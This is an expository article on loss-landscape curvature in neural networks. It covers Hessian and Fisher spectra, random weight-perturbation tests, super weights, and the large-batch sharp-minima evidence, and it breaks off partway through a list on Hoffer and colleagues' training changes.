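# Loss-landscape sharpness and the sensitivity of trained neural networks to random weight perturbations

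## What curvature of the log-likelihood surface means

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Its loss landscape is its prediction error, or loss, as a function of those weights. Training moves the weights to a point where the loss is low, and sharpness measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from that point. Researchers estimate sharpness by computing the curvature of the loss or by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much worse the network performs. Sharpness matters in practice because engineers round a trained network's weights to fewer bits to save memory, and further training shifts them. Researchers have also long disagreed about whether networks in flat regions of the landscape perform better on new data.

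### From weights to a surface

A network that classifies images or predicts text ends in a list of scores, the logits, one for each possible output. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

p(y = c | x, θ) = exp(f_c) / Σ_i exp(f_i)

Here x is the input, θ is the set of all the weights, and f_c is the logit for output c. In a language model, x is a stretch of text, and each c is a token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

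Now take N examples, each an input x_n with the output y_n that actually went with it. The log-likelihood is the sum of log p(y_n | x_n, θ) over all of them. Since the data stay fixed, this number depends only on θ, and every setting of the weights therefore has a height. With two weights the heights form a surface over a plane. With seven billion weights nobody can draw the surface, but the definition is the same, and its peaks are the settings that make the observed data most probable. Practitioners flip the sign and divide by N:

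L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_n log p(y_n | x_n, θ)

The training loss L is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of training examples. Changing the sign turns maxima into minima, which suits algorithms written to minimise, and dividing makes the loss comparable between data sets of different sizes. Neither step changes which weights are best, so minimising L is the same as standard maximum-likelihood estimation, as *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains.

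Researchers often report a language model's loss L as perplexity, which is exp(L). A model that spread its probability evenly over 19 tokens at every position would have a perplexity of 19. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 19.04, or a loss of about 2.95, for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, on a sample of public text. Adding δ to the loss multiplies the perplexity by exp(δ).

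The gradient, g, is the list of slopes of L, one for each weight. The simplest training step multiplies g by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Learning-rate decay is the reduction of that number late in training. The batch size is the number of examples used to estimate the gradient for one step. Pre-training is the long initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text of every kind. According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026), pre-training for OLMo-2 7B covered four trillion tokens and took more than 90% of the computation. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training on narrower data, such as mathematics problems.

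### Slope and curvature

The gradient describes the tilt of the surface at one point. How the tilt changes from there is the business of the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Together they give the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss after a small change δ in the weights:

L(θ+δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

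The last term, which describes curvature, is easier to interpret when δ is split along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors u_i, with H u_i = λ_i u_i. Each eigenvalue λ_i is the second derivative of the loss along u_i, so the surface bends upward in that direction if λ_i is positive and downward if it is negative. If a_i is the component of δ along u_i, the curvature term becomes ½ Σ_i λ_i a_i², with no interaction between directions. An eigenvector usually combines many individual weights. Sharpness is usually defined as the largest eigenvalue.

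Suppose a model is at a minimum, where g is zero, with curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.1 in the sharp direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by 1.65, taking it from 19 to about 31, for example. The same step in the flat direction raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005, too little for an ordinary evaluation to detect. Raising the loss by 0.5 in that direction would take a step of 10, a hundred times as long. A step of 0.1 at 45 degrees between the two directions raises the loss by 0.25, almost all of it from the sharp direction. Random noise spreads over every direction, so the average increase in loss depends on the sum of the eigenvalues.

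*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the full Hessian of a very small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare, with a simplified task in which each character moves one place along the alphabet. The top eigenvalue was about 217, and most of the others were near zero. Under the second-order expansion, a step of 0.1 along the top eigenvector would add 1.1 to the loss and roughly triple the perplexity. But the expansion is reliable only for small steps, and how small depends on the network. The eigenvalues also depend on the units of the weights, so a curvature of 100 is not large or small in itself.

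The Hessian of a large model is too big to store. With seven billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. But a computer can multiply it by a chosen vector v without storing it. The computer calculates the gradient twice, with the weights shifted from their original values by a tiny distance ε along v and then by the same distance in the opposite direction, and divides the difference by 2ε. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this method on language models with up to 120 billion weights. The Lanczos algorithm, an iterative procedure, estimates the distribution of the eigenvalues from a modest number of these products.

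### Fisher information

Statisticians studied the curvature of the log-likelihood long before there were neural networks, to judge how far to trust an estimate. If the log-likelihood has a narrow peak, a slightly different parameter value makes the data much less probable. *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) gives the standard interpretation that a peaked surface indicates a reliable estimate and a flat one an uncertain estimate, since neighbouring values are then about equally plausible. The curvature at the peak, with its sign reversed to make it positive, is the Fisher information, and its inverse approximates the variance of the estimate.

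In the two-direction example, suppose the loss comes from 10,000 independent examples. The total information in a direction is the number of examples times the curvature, and the standard error is one over its square root. That comes to 0.001 for the sharp direction and 0.1 for the flat one. So the data fix the weights a hundred times more precisely along the sharp direction, and an error there of given size costs 10,000 times more. Both follow from the same second derivative. Where the curvature is exactly zero the data do not determine the weights at all, and moving them costs nothing to second order. (The standard errors assume a well-specified model at its true maximum, which large networks satisfy poorly; the geometric point does not need that assumption.)

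Fisher information also has a meaning that does not refer to errors of estimation. Write

F = (1/N) Σ_n E[ ∇log p(y | x_n, θ) ∇log p(y | x_n, θ)ᵀ ]

where the expectation runs over outputs y drawn from the model's own probabilities. To compare the model before and after a weight change, one can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, with the average taken under one of them. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The divergence therefore has no slope at δ = 0, and its leading term is quadratic. That term is ½ δᵀFδ, averaged over the inputs, and to this order it does not matter which of the two models comes first. F thus converts a distance in weight space into a change in predictions.

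A change in predictions is not always a deterioration, and this is where F and H part company. F averages over outputs that the model would produce, whereas H uses the outputs in the data. For a softmax network the exact relation is

H = F + (1/N) Σ_n Σ_c [ p(c | x_n, θ) − 1(y_n = c) ] ∇²f_c(x_n, θ)

The term in square brackets is the residual, which is the probability the model gave to output c, minus 1 if c was the right answer and minus 0 if it was not. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between the two matrices. The bound shrinks with the residuals and reaches zero when the model fits the data perfectly. The extra term is also absent if the logits are linear in the weights, and it averages out if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Text is never fully predictable, so for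 a language model the agreement has to come mainly from this averaging. H can have negative eigenvalues, since a weight change may improve the fit, but F cannot, because a KL divergence is never negative.

The distinction seems to matter less for the sharp directions. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) separated the two terms in image classifiers and found that the large, isolated eigenvalues came from the term that equals F for these networks, while most of the remaining spread came from the residual term. The sharp directions are therefore mostly the ones along which predictions change fastest.

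A third matrix, the "empirical Fisher", uses the training labels in place of outputs drawn from the model. Many machine-learning papers call it simply the Fisher, which causes confusion. Kunstner and colleagues show that it does not in general capture curvature, even in linear regression.

### Why most directions are nearly flat

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie in a bulk around zero, with a few outliers far above it. Only the bulk grew when they enlarged the network and kept the same data, and only the outliers moved when they changed the data and kept the same network. The bulk near zero also appears at larger scale, for instance in the 2018 measurements on image classifiers, which included a network with 28 million weights and 50,000 training examples.

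This is partly because each example can constrain F in no more directions than the network has outputs. With ten outputs, 50,000 examples constrain it in at most 500,000 directions, which leaves over 27 million in which F is exactly zero. Some directions are flat regardless of the number of examples. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so if the final layer has a bias for each output, shifting all the biases by the same amount has no effect on them.

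However, the counting argument is not a full explanation. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) points out that the bulk persists even when examples far outnumber weights, where the count rules nothing out. Arjevani instead attributes the spectrum to symmetry. Close to the trained network there is a more symmetric configuration, whose Hessian must have many zero eigenvalues and many equal ones. Restoring the original set-up breaks the symmetry and slightly splits the equal eigenvalues, which produces the clusters and outliers. In one family of solutions for data with k classes, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues of the symmetric configuration stay away from zero. The detailed analysis covers three-layer networks, and the treatment of language-model architectures is still a sketch, so it remains open how much of a large model's flatness arises this way.

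Flat directions can still affect what a network does. Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature in OLMo-2 7B with an approximation to F and removed the low-curvature components from parts of three layers. Perplexity rose only from 19.04 to 22.84, but the share of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Arithmetic scores dropped to between 66% and 74% of their former level, while logical reasoning barely suffered. Their explanation is that curvature is an average over data, so a direction that many inputs share keeps a high curvature, whereas one that matters greatly to only a handful of inputs looks flat. The removal was a large change, well outside the range of a second-order expansion. The approximation also treats each weight matrix separately, which calls for some caution because Granziol and Juarev found, in a smaller language model,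 that ignoring the coupling between layers gave errors almost as large as the quantity they were computing.

### Why training rarely ends at a minimum

At an exact minimum the gradient is zero and no eigenvalue is negative. Language models usually still have a nonzero gradient, for a reason that the two-direction example illustrates. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the valley floor by one minus 0.01 times the curvature. In the sharp direction the distance reaches zero in one step. In the flat direction each step multiplies it by 0.9999, so 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps. A much higher learning rate would shrink it faster but would make the weights overshoot in the sharp direction.

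In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) use this contrast to propose a picture of pre-training as a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights bounce between the sides while drifting slowly downstream. Learning-rate decay damps the bouncing, and the loss drops quickly as the weights settle toward the river, though they do not reach its end. The picture is a conjecture with some direct support. Along the straight line between two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the period of constant learning rate, the loss has the shape of a valley, while between two from the decay period it falls steadily.

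Training also stops for reasons unrelated to any minimum. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) trained the language models BERT and GPT-2 on data sets so large that training ended before one full pass. The gradient may not be shrinking when training stops. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) describes a 120-million-weight model whose gradient more than doubled in length toward the end of the run. The paper attributes this to an interaction among the learning-rate schedule, the layers that normalise the network's internal signals, and weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights toward zero.

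Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, measured on Wikipedia text. They call the result only indicative because they do not know the details of how OpenAI trained the model or on what data. Every measurement of this kind also depends on the data set used, since each data set has its own loss surface over the same weights. A model at a minimum of the loss for its training text may be on a slope for any other text.

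## What a random weight perturbation measures and what it misses

With random noise, researchers can gauge the curvature around a trained network without computing any second derivatives. The test has five steps:

1. Measure the loss on a fixed set of examples.
2. Draw a separate random number for every weight, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ (the noise scale).
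3. Add the numbers to the weights and measure the loss again on the same examples.
4. Restore the original weights and repeat steps 2 and 3 with new numbers.
5. Average the changes in loss.

The result is the network's noise sensitivity at that σ. Like the Hessian, it depends on the data set as well as the weights.

### The average rise in loss

Call the vector of random numbers δ. By the second-order expansion, the loss changes by gᵀδ + ½ Σ_ij H_ij δ_i δ_j. Most of this cancels in the average. Each δ_i has mean zero, so the slope term gᵀδ contributes nothing. Products of two different numbers also average to zero, because the draws are independent. Only the squares δ_i² remain, each with mean σ²:

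E[L(θ+δ)] − L(θ) ≈ (σ²/2) Σ_i H_ii = (σ²/2) Tr(H)

The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The derivation does not require the weights to be at a minimum.

Individual draws vary around this average. For normal noise the variance is

Var[L(θ+δ) − L(θ)] ≈ σ²‖g‖² + (σ⁴/2) Σ_i λ_i²

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The part with ‖g‖ comes from the slope and the rest from curvature. At small σ the slope dominates, since its typical contribution to one draw is proportional to σ, whereas the average rise is proportional to σ². A simple remedy is to evaluate each draw twice, at θ+δ and at θ−δ, and average the two results. The slope then cancels within each pair.

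### The worst direction

Worst-case sensitivity is the largest rise in loss that any weight change of length ρ can cause. At a minimum the rise is ½ Σ_i λ_i a_i², where a_i is the component of the change along eigenvector i and the squares a_i² add up to ρ². It is greatest when the whole length lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue:

max [L(θ+δ) − L(θ)] ≈ (ρ²/2) λ_max

Away from a minimum, the slope can add up to ρ‖g‖.

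A fair comparison between random noise and the worst-case perturbation gives both the same length ρ. Noise of scale σ on n weights has a length very close to σ√n. With ρ = σ√n, the average rise in loss from noise is (ρ²/2) Tr(H)/n, so it depends on the mean eigenvalue of the Hessian H, while the worst-case rise depends on the largest eigenvalue.

Random noise can raise the loss far less than a displacement of the same length along a sharp direction. Take a network at a minimum with a million weights, where ten Hessian eigenvalues are 100 and all the others are 0.001. The ten sharp directions contribute 1,000 to the trace, and the flat ones together contribute almost exactly the same. For a total displacement of 0.1, the noise must have a standard deviation σ of 0.0001 per weight, and the average rise in loss is ½ × 0.0001² × 2,000 = 0.00001. A displacement of the same length along a sharp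 direction raises the loss by ½ × 0.1² × 100 = 0.5, which is 50,000 times as much. Random noise would have to be about 224 times longer to raise the loss by that amount, and at that distance the quadratic formula would probably no longer hold.

This happens because a random direction in n dimensions has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along any given eigenvector. The ten sharp directions together therefore get one part in 100,000 of the squared length, and a displacement of 0.1 moves the weights only about 0.0001 along each of them. Trying more random directions barely helps, and a researcher could test a million without finding anything worrying. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) uses a bound on how far a quadratic form in a random vector strays from its mean. In this example, the bound implies that fewer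 than one draw in 20,000 raises the loss by more than 0.00003.

The average also does not show how the curvature is distributed. If all million eigenvalues were 0.002, the trace and the noise sensitivity would be the same as before, but the worst displacement of length 0.1 would raise the loss by only 0.00001. The spread between draws does depend on the distribution. The standard deviation of the loss increase is 22% of the average with ten sharp directions and 0.14% with equal eigenvalues. A study that reports only the average omits this information, and a study that uses noise sensitivity as a stand-in for the top eigenvalue has to compare the two, as some work on longer pre-training does.

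### Estimating eigenvalues without the full Hessian

Finding the worst direction requires Hessian-vector products. Granziol and Juarev obtain them from gradients at two shifted points. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), a software library for this purpose, uses exact differentiation instead. It calculates the gradient, takes its dot product with a fixed vector v, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the weights. This gives Hv and takes about as much computation as calculating one more gradient.

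Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H and rescaling it to length one. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the sharpest direction gradually dominates. In the million-weight example, one multiplication puts 99.999% of the squared length in the ten sharp directions. Real spectra have a smaller gap, so they need more steps. The method converges on the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative.

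Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by drawing a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computing vᵀHv. The average over draws is Tr(H), by the same cancellation as in the noise test. The method needs no σ and has no slope term, because it takes the derivatives exactly at the current weights. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025), for example, uses 100 random vectors to estimate the trace for an image classifier and the Lanczos algorithm to compute the top 50 eigenvalues.

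Lanczos keeps the whole sequence v, Hv, H²v and so on, makes the vectors orthogonal, and solves a small eigenvalue problem in the space they span. Each resulting eigenvalue represents a group of H's eigenvalues. If v is random, the share of its squared length along a group's eigenvectors shows roughly how many eigenvalues the group contains.

The number of products determines how much of the spectrum this resolves. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give the rule of thumb that m products resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. They used 1,200 products on a language model with 150 million weights and reached eigenvalues less than a millionth of the largest. Storing the vectors took about 750 gigabytes, divided among 16 processors. One random starting vector was enough because each value in the lower part of the spectrum already averages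 over a very large group of eigenvalues. By the same rule, the ten products that Granziol and Juarev used on their 120-billion-weight model would resolve eigenvalues only down to about a hundredth of the largest.

Estimating Hessian-vector products from the difference between gradients at two nearby weight settings also requires choosing a step size. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Granziol and Juarev found isolated large eigenvalues with steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. These outliers disappeared at 0.00001, where rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients, and at 0.01, where the curvature changes over the length of the step.

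### What measured spectra look like

In early work, Sagun and colleagues computed the eigenvalues exactly, but only for networks of a few thousand weights trained on artificial data with between 2 and 50 classes. The number of eigenvalues above the gap matched the number of classes. The pattern was less consistent in image classifiers with up to tens of millions of weights. Ghorbani and colleagues also found more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues close to zero in these networks, but large outliers appeared mainly in those without batch normalisation, which standardises a network's internal signals across each batch.

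Flat directions can still affect the network's sensitivity to random noise, even though their eigenvalues are close to zero. In a 32-layer network without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero contributed almost half of the sum of all the eigenvalues' absolute values. The even split in the million-weight example is therefore plausible.

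Random perturbations can also miss strong curvature when negative eigenvalues offset positive ones. For an 18-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the same paper reports that the positive eigenvalues sum to 0.449 and the negative ones to −0.434, in normalised units. Taken at face value, these figures make the trace only about 3% as large as the sum of the positive eigenvalues. Random noise would then raise the loss only slightly on average, even though the surface curves strongly upward in some directions and downward in others.

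Meterez and colleagues report the most detailed spectrum of a language model. At small and medium batch sizes, it had a head of about 8,192 large eigenvalues, roughly the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which produces the logits. The remaining eigenvalues formed a long tail, spread over the layers in proportion to their number of weights. In the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals F for a softmax network, the eigenvalue of rank i fell roughly as i to the power −0.96. At that rate, the eigenvalues ranked from one million to ten million add slightly more to the trace than those ranked from 100,000 to one million. So a large part of the model's noise sensitivity may come from directions that each look flat on their own.

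Plots of the loss along two random directions had suggested that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the landscape smoother. Measured spectra only partly support this. Yao and colleagues object that two directions reveal little about a network with millions of them, but their own measurements agreed with the plots. Removing the connections slightly raised the top eigenvalue and the trace at every depth from 20 to 56 layers. Ghorbani and colleagues found the opposite in a 32-layer network, where removing the connections shrank all the eigenvalues toward zero. Differences in how the two groups trained their networks may explain the conflict. Yao and colleagues also found that the effect of batch normalisation depends on depth, since removing it lowered the trace in a 20-layer network but raised it sharply in networks of 32 and 38 layers.

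### Choices that change the result

Which of two models of different sizes appears more sensitive to noise can depend on whether the experimenter fixes σ or the total length of the perturbation. The average rise in loss depends on the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues at fixed σ, but on their mean at fixed length. Adding a million weights that have no effect on the output to a million-weight network would therefore leave the average rise unchanged at fixed σ and halve it at fixed length. At the same σ, the perturbation is also much longer in a larger model. Noise with σ = 0.001 has a length of 1 in a model with a million weights and about 84 in one with seven billion.

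Equal noise on every weight is a convention, not a necessity. If weight i receives noise of scale σs_i, the expected rise becomes

(σ²/2) Σ_i s_i² H_ii

Relative noise sets s_i to the size of the weight, or gives all weights in a filter or layer the same s, based on their typical size. One motive is to keep the measured sensitivity from changing when the weights are rescaled. The choice of scale also affects which parts of a network appear fragile. Meterez and colleagues computed spectra with and without scaling each weight by its step size under Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. At the largest batch size, this scaling removed the head of the unembedding layer's spectrum. The most extreme eigenvalues, many of them negative, were in the layers that feed the model's internal neurons.

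The number of draws needed depends heavily on the slope. In the million-weight example, five pairs of draws at +δ and −δ reduce the standard error to 10% of the average rise. If the network is not at a minimum and its gradient has length 1, the change in loss from a single unpaired draw has a standard deviation ten times the average rise, and 46% of draws lower the loss. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 10,000 draws.

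Rounding can also erase small noise. Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. If σ is 0.0001, most weights of that size round back to their original values. Converting the weights to a more precise format before adding the noise avoids this.

The second-order formula becomes inaccurate when the noise is large. For normal noise and a smooth loss, the exact average rise is σ²/2 times the Hessian trace averaged over perturbed weights, with noise scales between zero and σ. As σ grows, the test therefore measures curvature in the surrounding region more than curvature at the original weights. Doubling σ is a practical check, because the average rise should quadruple while the quadratic approximation holds.

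How far the approximation holds also depends on the stage of training. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss at saved checkpoints with a quadratic approximation based on the Gauss–Newton matrix, continued training on the approximation, and evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss. From the halfway point, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the training run. From the 90% mark, it did so for at least 8.4% of the run, and the experiment could measure no more than 10%. The learning rate was lower by then, so the weights were also moving less. Because the experiment used training steps rather than random perturbations, the result does not directly give a safe value of σ.

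The measured effect of a perturbation also depends on whether researchers use loss or accuracy. The trace formula applies to the loss, which changes whenever the probability of the correct output changes, while accuracy changes only when the model's top-ranked answer does. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few especially influential weights to zero in OLMo-7B. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, about as bad as guessing evenly among 42,000 tokens, but accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The scoring compares just four fixed answers, and their order can stay the same even when the model can no longer write coherent text. Accuracy is also an imprecise measure of the effects of small noise, because the sampling error alone is about 0.9 percentage points with the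 2,376 questions in that test.

### Damage that a few weights can cause

The sharp directions in the million-weight example could each combine many weights, but in some language models, removing a single weight can do severe damage. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one such weight, which they called a super weight, to zero can multiply perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary for general readers, lists between one and six super weights in each of nine open models, with just one in Llama-7B. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights from a model, including some larger than the super weight, did only slight harm.

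A super weight typically sits in an early layer, in the matrix that carries the output of the layer's neurons back into the model's main stream of signals. It produces one exceptionally large signal, which residual connections carry through the later layers. That signal keeps the probabilities of very common words such as "the" low. Without the super weight, those probabilities rise sharply and more meaningful words become less likely.

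Random noise barely changes a super weight. Suppose the super weight in a seven-billion-weight model has the value 1, and removing it raises perplexity a thousandfold. Removing it then moves the model a distance of 1 in weight space and raises the loss by 6.9. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves the whole model 84 times as far but typically shifts the super weight by only 0.001. If the damage grew with the square of that shift, the super weight would add about 0.000007 to the loss. Relative noise of 1% would shift it by 0.01 and add about 0.0007, which is still easy to overlook. The Hessian might also miss the danger, because the collapse may begin only when the weight is far from its trained value.

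Super weights are not universal, or at least not easy to find. Subramanian and colleagues reproduced the collapse in all five models for which they used the published positions. In five other models they removed the largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect. The influential positions seemed to be a lasting property of the model rather than of a particular text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights coincided with the largest internal signals in all 1,000 passages. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a coarser form of concentration, in which a very small number of experts are pivotal in models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts.

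Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, looked for brittle weights with a score based on Fisher information. For one weight w and one input, the score is

FI = (∂ log p(ŷ)/∂w)² / Σ_y p(y) (∂ log p(y)/∂w)²

where ŷ is the answer the model prefers and the sum runs over the possible answers. On geography questions, setting the highest-scoring 1% of weights in a Qwen2.5 model to zero pushed accuracy below the level of guessing. Removing a random 5% had little effect.

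The contrast was weaker when models had to write full responses. Removing 6% of Llama-2 13B's weights lowered its win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.43 to 0.38 when the weights were chosen by score and to 0.41 when they were chosen at random. Removing 8% of Llama-3 8B's weights lowered its win rate from 0.42 to 0.12 when they were chosen by score and to 0.30 when they were chosen at random. Even 1% of a seven-billion-weight model is 70 million weights, so sensitivity is much less concentrated here than in a super weight.

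Rescaling a weight leaves its score unchanged, which Dai and colleagues count as an advantage over sharpness. But this also means that a weight with a tiny effect on every answer scores as highly as one with effects a thousand times larger in the same proportions. The ranking therefore reflects how a weight's influence is divided among the answers, not how strong it is, so it is not obvious why removing the top-scoring weights does so much harm.

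Dai and colleagues also tried protecting high-scoring weights while merging two fine-tuned models, one for mathematics and one for medicine. When they merged by simple averaging, protection raised accuracy by about one percentage point in each subject, a small part of the accuracy lost in merging. Protection made almost no difference with another common method, which adds both models' weight changes to their shared base model.

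## Large-batch training and the first evidence on sharp minima

The idea that networks in flat regions generalize better, meaning they perform better on data they were not trained on, dates from the 1990s. In 2016, experiments on batch size provided the first well-known evidence for it in modern networks. They also led to the proposal that noise in the gradients causes the difference between flat and sharp minima.

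### The argument from description length

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and roughly constant. *Flat Minima* (1997) is the longer journal version. The argument relies on the minimum description length principle, which favours models that take few bits to write down. Many of the weights can be specified with fewer digits at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. A flat minimum therefore corresponds to a simpler network, which should be less likely to overfit the training data.

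The saving is easy to calculate under the second-order expansion. Suppose a rise of 0.005 in the loss is tolerable. The weights can then move 0.01 either way in a direction with curvature 100, and 1 either way in a direction with curvature 0.01. The second interval is a hundred times as wide, so specifying it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, fewer bits. Over all directions, the number of bits is a constant plus

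½ Σ_i log₂ λ_i

Unlike the top eigenvalue and the trace, this measure of flatness depends only on relative changes in curvature. Reducing a curvature from 0.01 to 0.0025 saves one bit, as does reducing one from 100 to 25.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned the idea into a training method. They considered the largest box around the weights within which the error changed little, and added a penalty that grew as the box shrank. They tested the method on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest achievable error rate on new points was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks exceeded this limit by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten networks trained with the penalty exceeded it by at most 0.25. But the penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the gain may have come from the smaller network. They also assume in their theoretical argument that the best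 solutions to the full task are not sharp, which is part of what needs to be shown.

### Small and large batches compared

Large batches let many processors share the work of computing one gradient, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way did worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared batches of 256 examples with batches containing a tenth of the training data, or 5,000 images for the CIFAR collections of small photographs. They trained six networks with Adam, each from five random starting points, until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

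Their sharpness measure is a form of worst-case sensitivity, not an eigenvalue:

100 × [max L(θ+δ) − L(θ)] / [1 + L(θ)], with |δ_i| ≤ ε(|θ_i| + 1) for every weight

The maximum runs over a box around the trained weights. With ε = 0.001, a weight near zero can move by up to 0.001 and a weight of 1 by up to 0.002. The results below are for this box.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, large batch |
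|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, speech (TIMIT) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

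A value of 707 means that the loss can rise by about 7 when it starts near zero. Assigning equal probability to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would give a loss of 2.3, so these tiny weight changes can make the network assign high probability to wrong classes.

The exact sharpness values are less reliable than the contrast between large-batch and small-batch minima. Keskar and colleagues searched for the maximum loss with only ten steps of an optimiser, so the true maximum may be higher. Halving ε should divide the measure by four if the loss is quadratic, but the observed factor ranged from 1.5 to 5.3. Small changes to every weight also add up to a large total displacement, so the measure is only loosely related to the Hessian's top eigenvalue.

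Sampling around the large-batch solutions suggested that the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. But when Keskar and colleagues restricted the search to 100 random directions, the large-batch networks were still 12 to 84 times as sharp as the small-batch ones, compared with 9 to 223 times in the full space.

In all six cases the sharper network was less accurate, but a larger difference in sharpness did not always come with a larger difference in accuracy. On handwritten digits, the sharper network was 167 times as sharp as the other and 0.2 points less accurate. For the deep network on CIFAR-100, it was 33 times as sharp and 5.3 points less accurate. This does not refute a connection, because the tasks differ in difficulty, but six pairs of networks cannot show how much accuracy falls for a given increase in sharpness.

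### Gradient noise as the proposed cause

The gradient from a batch equals the gradient over all the data plus a random error whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Increasing the batch size from 256 examples to 5,000 makes the typical error about 4.4 times smaller. Keskar and colleagues propose that the larger errors in small-batch training push the weights out of narrow valleys until they reach one wide enough to hold them. In their account, the errors in large-batch training are too small to do this, so the weights settle in a sharp valley near the starting point. Consistent with this, small-batch solutions were 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as large-batch solutions.

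To test the idea, they trained a network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with batches of 256, saved the weights after each epoch, and started a large-batch run from each of the 100 checkpoints. The runs from the earliest checkpoints still ended in sharp regions with poor accuracy, while those from later checkpoints ended in flatter regions with better accuracy. Large-batch training can evidently stay in a flat region and seems to have trouble only in finding one.

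However, this does not isolate noise as the cause, because the later checkpoints had also received many more weight updates. An epoch with batches of 256 contains about 20 times as many updates as one with batches of 5,000.

### Closing the gap with more updates

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argue that the real problem was the number of updates. They found that early in training, while the learning rate was high, the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. If 1,000 updates move the weights a certain distance, moving them twice as far takes about a million. The same pattern arises in physics when a particle wanders over a random landscape and has to cross ever higher barriers to get further away.

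They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 in most of their experiments and changed three things about large-batch training:

- They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, here √32 or about 5.7, so that the random part of each update had the same variance as before.
- They computed the statistics for batch normalisation on groups of 128 examples within the large batch.
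- They trained for 32 times as many epochs, which made the number of updates equal.

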